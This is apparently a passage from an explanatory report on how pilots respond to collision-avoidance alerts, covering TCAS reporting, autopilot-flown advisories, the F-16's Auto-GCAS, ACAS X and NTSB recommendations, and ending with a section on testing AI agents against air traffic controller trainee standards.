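If the crew haven't filed a report, only a designated gatekeeper may contact them, and the crew's identity stays protected because pilots who fear punishment may conceal what happened. Analysts should also investigate any RA that seems to have had no cause, since the equipment may be at fault, and report it to the manufacturer if necessary.

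IATA and EUROCONTROL say that nuisance advisories and other operational problems have fallen significantly. They credit improvements in TCAS software, training guidance, procedures and reporting, but the effect of training or feedback can't be separated from the rest.

A single airline would need years to measure the effect. If its pilots fly 300,000 hours a year and receive RAs at the European rate, they will get about 46 a year. To reliably detect a rise in correct responses from 55% to 70%, the airline would need roughly 160 RAs before the programme and 160 after, or about seven years of data. Several airlines could get an answer much sooner by pooling their records. IATA already runs a shared database, which contained 2,434 RAs from January 2017 to October 2021.

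Feedback is also limited because a pilot who learns from a debriefing that their climb was too weak may not receive another RA for years. The airline may benefit more than the pilot, because it can look for patterns across crews and change its training.

### An autopilot that flies the command

On some Airbus aircraft, the autopilot can fly the RA. Airbus describes the sequence:

1. A traffic advisory arms a special autopilot mode, and the pilots see "TCAS" on the display that shows which modes are ready.
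2. If an RA follows, the mode engages and the autopilot aims for a vertical speed 200 feet per minute inside the green range. The pilots check that the aircraft reaches it.
3. After "Clear of conflict", the autopilot returns towards the previously selected altitude at 1,000 feet per minute.

The pilots can also fly the manoeuvre by hand, following steering cues on the display, or return to the standard procedure at any time. A separate function is meant to prevent the RA. If a traffic advisory sounds when the aircraft is close to its assigned altitude, the autopilot begins to level off earlier and more gently.

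In radar records, pilots often respond to a resolution advisory (RA) too late, too weakly or too strongly. Having the autopilot fly the manoeuvre addresses this. The pilot can still overrule it, but the aircraft now follows the advisory if the pilot does nothing. In Airbus's analysis of more than 130,000 flights by A350s and A380s, crews left the autopilot on in 91% of RA situations, which the company takes as evidence that crews have confidence in the system.

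That figure may rest on few cases. IATA and EUROCONTROL report that RAs were most frequent above 10,000 feet, at 0.18 per 1,000 flights. At that rate, 130,000 flights would produce only about 23 RAs in that altitude range. Leaving the autopilot on is also weak evidence of confidence, because a startled crew might do the same. The crew's reason may not matter for safety as long as the autopilot flies the manoeuvre correctly.

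The case against automatic flying is that crews may be unprepared when it is unavailable. The mode can fail to engage, and pilots may fly older aircraft that don't have it. In an analysis from around 2022, Airbus found that the mode was active on only slightly more than 30% of A320-family and A330 aircraft, although many more had the necessary equipment. Pilots therefore have to learn both procedures and recognise which one applies. Written guidance can also confuse them. IATA's short summary, *Assessment of pilot response to TCAS RA guidance material*, tells crews to disengage the autopilot during an RA, while the 2022 guidance exempts aircraft that are flying the RA correctly on autopilot.

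### Waiting until the pilot should already have acted

The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto-GCAS) on the United States Air Force's F-16 fighter can take control without needing the pilot's approval. It is meant to stop pilots from flying a working aircraft into the ground. When only 1.5 seconds remain to avoid the ground, it rolls the wings level and pulls up at 5 g, five times the normal force of gravity.

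The designers made it wait this long to avoid *nuisance activations*, in which it would take control before the pilot thought it necessary. To choose the threshold, they had test pilots fly towards the ground and rate how anxious they felt with different amounts of time remaining. Koltai, Ho and colleagues, in *Influence of Cultural, Organizational, and Automation Capability on Human Automation Trust*, studied 15 test pilots who had flown with the system. The pilots said it did not act sooner than they would have, and that this increased their trust in it.

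This timing removes most reasons for disagreement. Pilots who have seen the ground will normally pull up before the system needs to act, so a pilot who hasn't pulled up with 1.5 seconds left has probably lost track of the ground or lost consciousness.

Many of the pilots said that they trusted the system before they had flown with it because they respected the engineers and managers behind it. They thought that older pilots might be slower to accept it, and Koltai and colleagues heard that some in the Air Force believed good pilots don't crash and so don't need such a system. These findings come from test pilots who had helped develop the system, and squadron pilots who had no part in that work may trust it less at first.

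An airliner can't wait so long to avoid another aircraft. Even if the autopilot responded instantly, the gentle manoeuvre that TCAS assumes would take about 15.6 seconds to gain the 350 feet of separation required at 7,000 feet. That long before a collision, a pilot could still reasonably expect the other aircraft to level off, so automatic collision avoidance for airliners has to act while the pilot might still disagree that it is necessary.

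### Fewer alerts, and alerts that say more

ACAS Xa, the successor to TCAS, should give crews fewer reasons to disagree. The FAA says it protects against collisions as well as TCAS does but gives fewer RAs, because it filters out many encounters with a low estimated risk. No ACAS X system was approved for European airspace when EUROCONTROL published a guide in April 2025, although a European Commission regulation from the same year accepts ACAS Xa.

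ACAS Xa's alerts are harder for pilots to understand than those of TCAS. Pilots can often work out which straight-line projection led TCAS to give a resolution advisory (RA), but ACAS Xa uses a large table of precomputed results. IATA and EUROCONTROL warn that the timing and type of ACAS Xa's alerts may differ from what pilots expect. This could weaken the trust of pilots who check each RA against their own prediction, though it may not matter to those who obey every RA.

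An optional extension, ACAS Xo, offers a more careful version of the allowance for aircraft in sight. A crew on a visual approach to parallel runways can designate one aircraft they can see within six nautical miles. The system then stops alerting the crew to that aircraft but still alerts them to all others. If the designated aircraft becomes part of a conflict with several aircraft, alerts about it resume automatically.

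ACAS Xo deals with the most dangerous kind of misidentification, in which a crew watch a harmless aircraft while another approaches unseen. Under the older allowance, they might ignore the resolution advisory (RA) because they believed they could see the aircraft that had triggered it. With ACAS Xo, if they have designated the harmless aircraft, the RA for the other one still sounds, and they know it must concern a different aircraft. The protection fails if they see one aircraft but select the symbol of another, or if the designated aircraft turns towards them.

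After the Potomac collision, the NTSB (2026) asked the FAA to improve several kinds of warning:

| Recommendation | Problem it addresses |
|---|---|
| Spoken traffic advisories that give the other aircraft's direction, distance and relative height, and whether it is climbing or descending | "Traffic, traffic" doesn't tell pilots where to look |
| Traffic symbols that show which way each aircraft is heading | Pilots have to work out its heading from successive positions |
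| Traffic displays with audible alerts on all aircraft in airspace where they must broadcast their position | A crew may not be looking at the display |
| ACAS X on new and existing aircraft that must carry TCAS, and a study of whether its alerts could work closer to the ground | The jet was too low to receive an RA |
| A helicopter version of ACAS X, once a standard exists, for flights around the busiest airports | The Army helicopter had no collision avoidance system |
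| Conflict alerts that reflect how serious the conflict is | Controllers got the same sound for minor and urgent conflicts |

The spoken directions could help most with misidentification, because a pilot who hears "ten o'clock" has a reason to doubt an aircraft seen at two o'clock. But they make the alert longer, and a crew on a busy approach may already be listening to the radio. Alerts closer to the ground could warn of a collision like the one over the Potomac, but they could also distract crews just before landing or make them abandon landings needlessly. So the NTSB asked the FAA to study lower limits before requiring them.

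### Testing AI agents as trainee controllers

Air traffic control may eventually include AI agents that choose instructions themselves. According to *Human-in-the-Loop Testing of AI Agents for Air Traffic Control* (Carvell, Thomas and colleagues, 2026), current tools predict conflicts but leave the decision to the controller. The paper's framework, part of Project Bluebird, tests agents on a simulator course that the British air traffic company NATS gives to new trainees. The course follows the UK regulator's requirements.

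Each agent controls simulated traffic in three half-hour exercises that its developers have not seen. Instructors grade its safety, planning, control of aircraft and coordination with neighbouring sectors, and an assessor then decides whether each is satisfactory. To check the grading, Carvell and colleagues had at least seven instructors score each of 19 recordings of human trainees and agents. The instructors agreed with one another moderately well (average rank correlation 0.59), and to a similar degree for agents and humans.

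The researchers tested two prototypes. Hawk follows rules based on interviews with experts, while Falcon searches for efficient routes that meet a set of constraints. In January 2025, both were unsatisfactory on safety, and Falcon passed only coordination. The developers revised Hawk using the instructors' comments, and in August it passed everything except safety.

Hawk kept all the aircraft far enough apart in the August test, but the instructors require a controller to *ensure* separation. This means giving instructions that keep aircraft apart even if the controller says nothing more. If two aircraft are on crossing paths, for example, a controller can tell one to climb only to a level 1,000 feet below the other. An agent that plans to intervene later may also keep them apart, but its plan can fail if a pilot responds slowly or the wind changes.

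The same standard would help a human supervisor who disagreed with an agent. The supervisor has time to question the agent's next instruction if the last one is safe without any follow-up, but if the aircraft will collide unless somebody acts, the supervisor and agent have to settle their disagreement in seconds.

The tests do not yet cover such disagreements. The instructors watch and grade the agents but do not work alongside them, and the framework leaves out communication and human factors. An agent could therefore pass without having to explain an instruction to a controller or respond to an objection.
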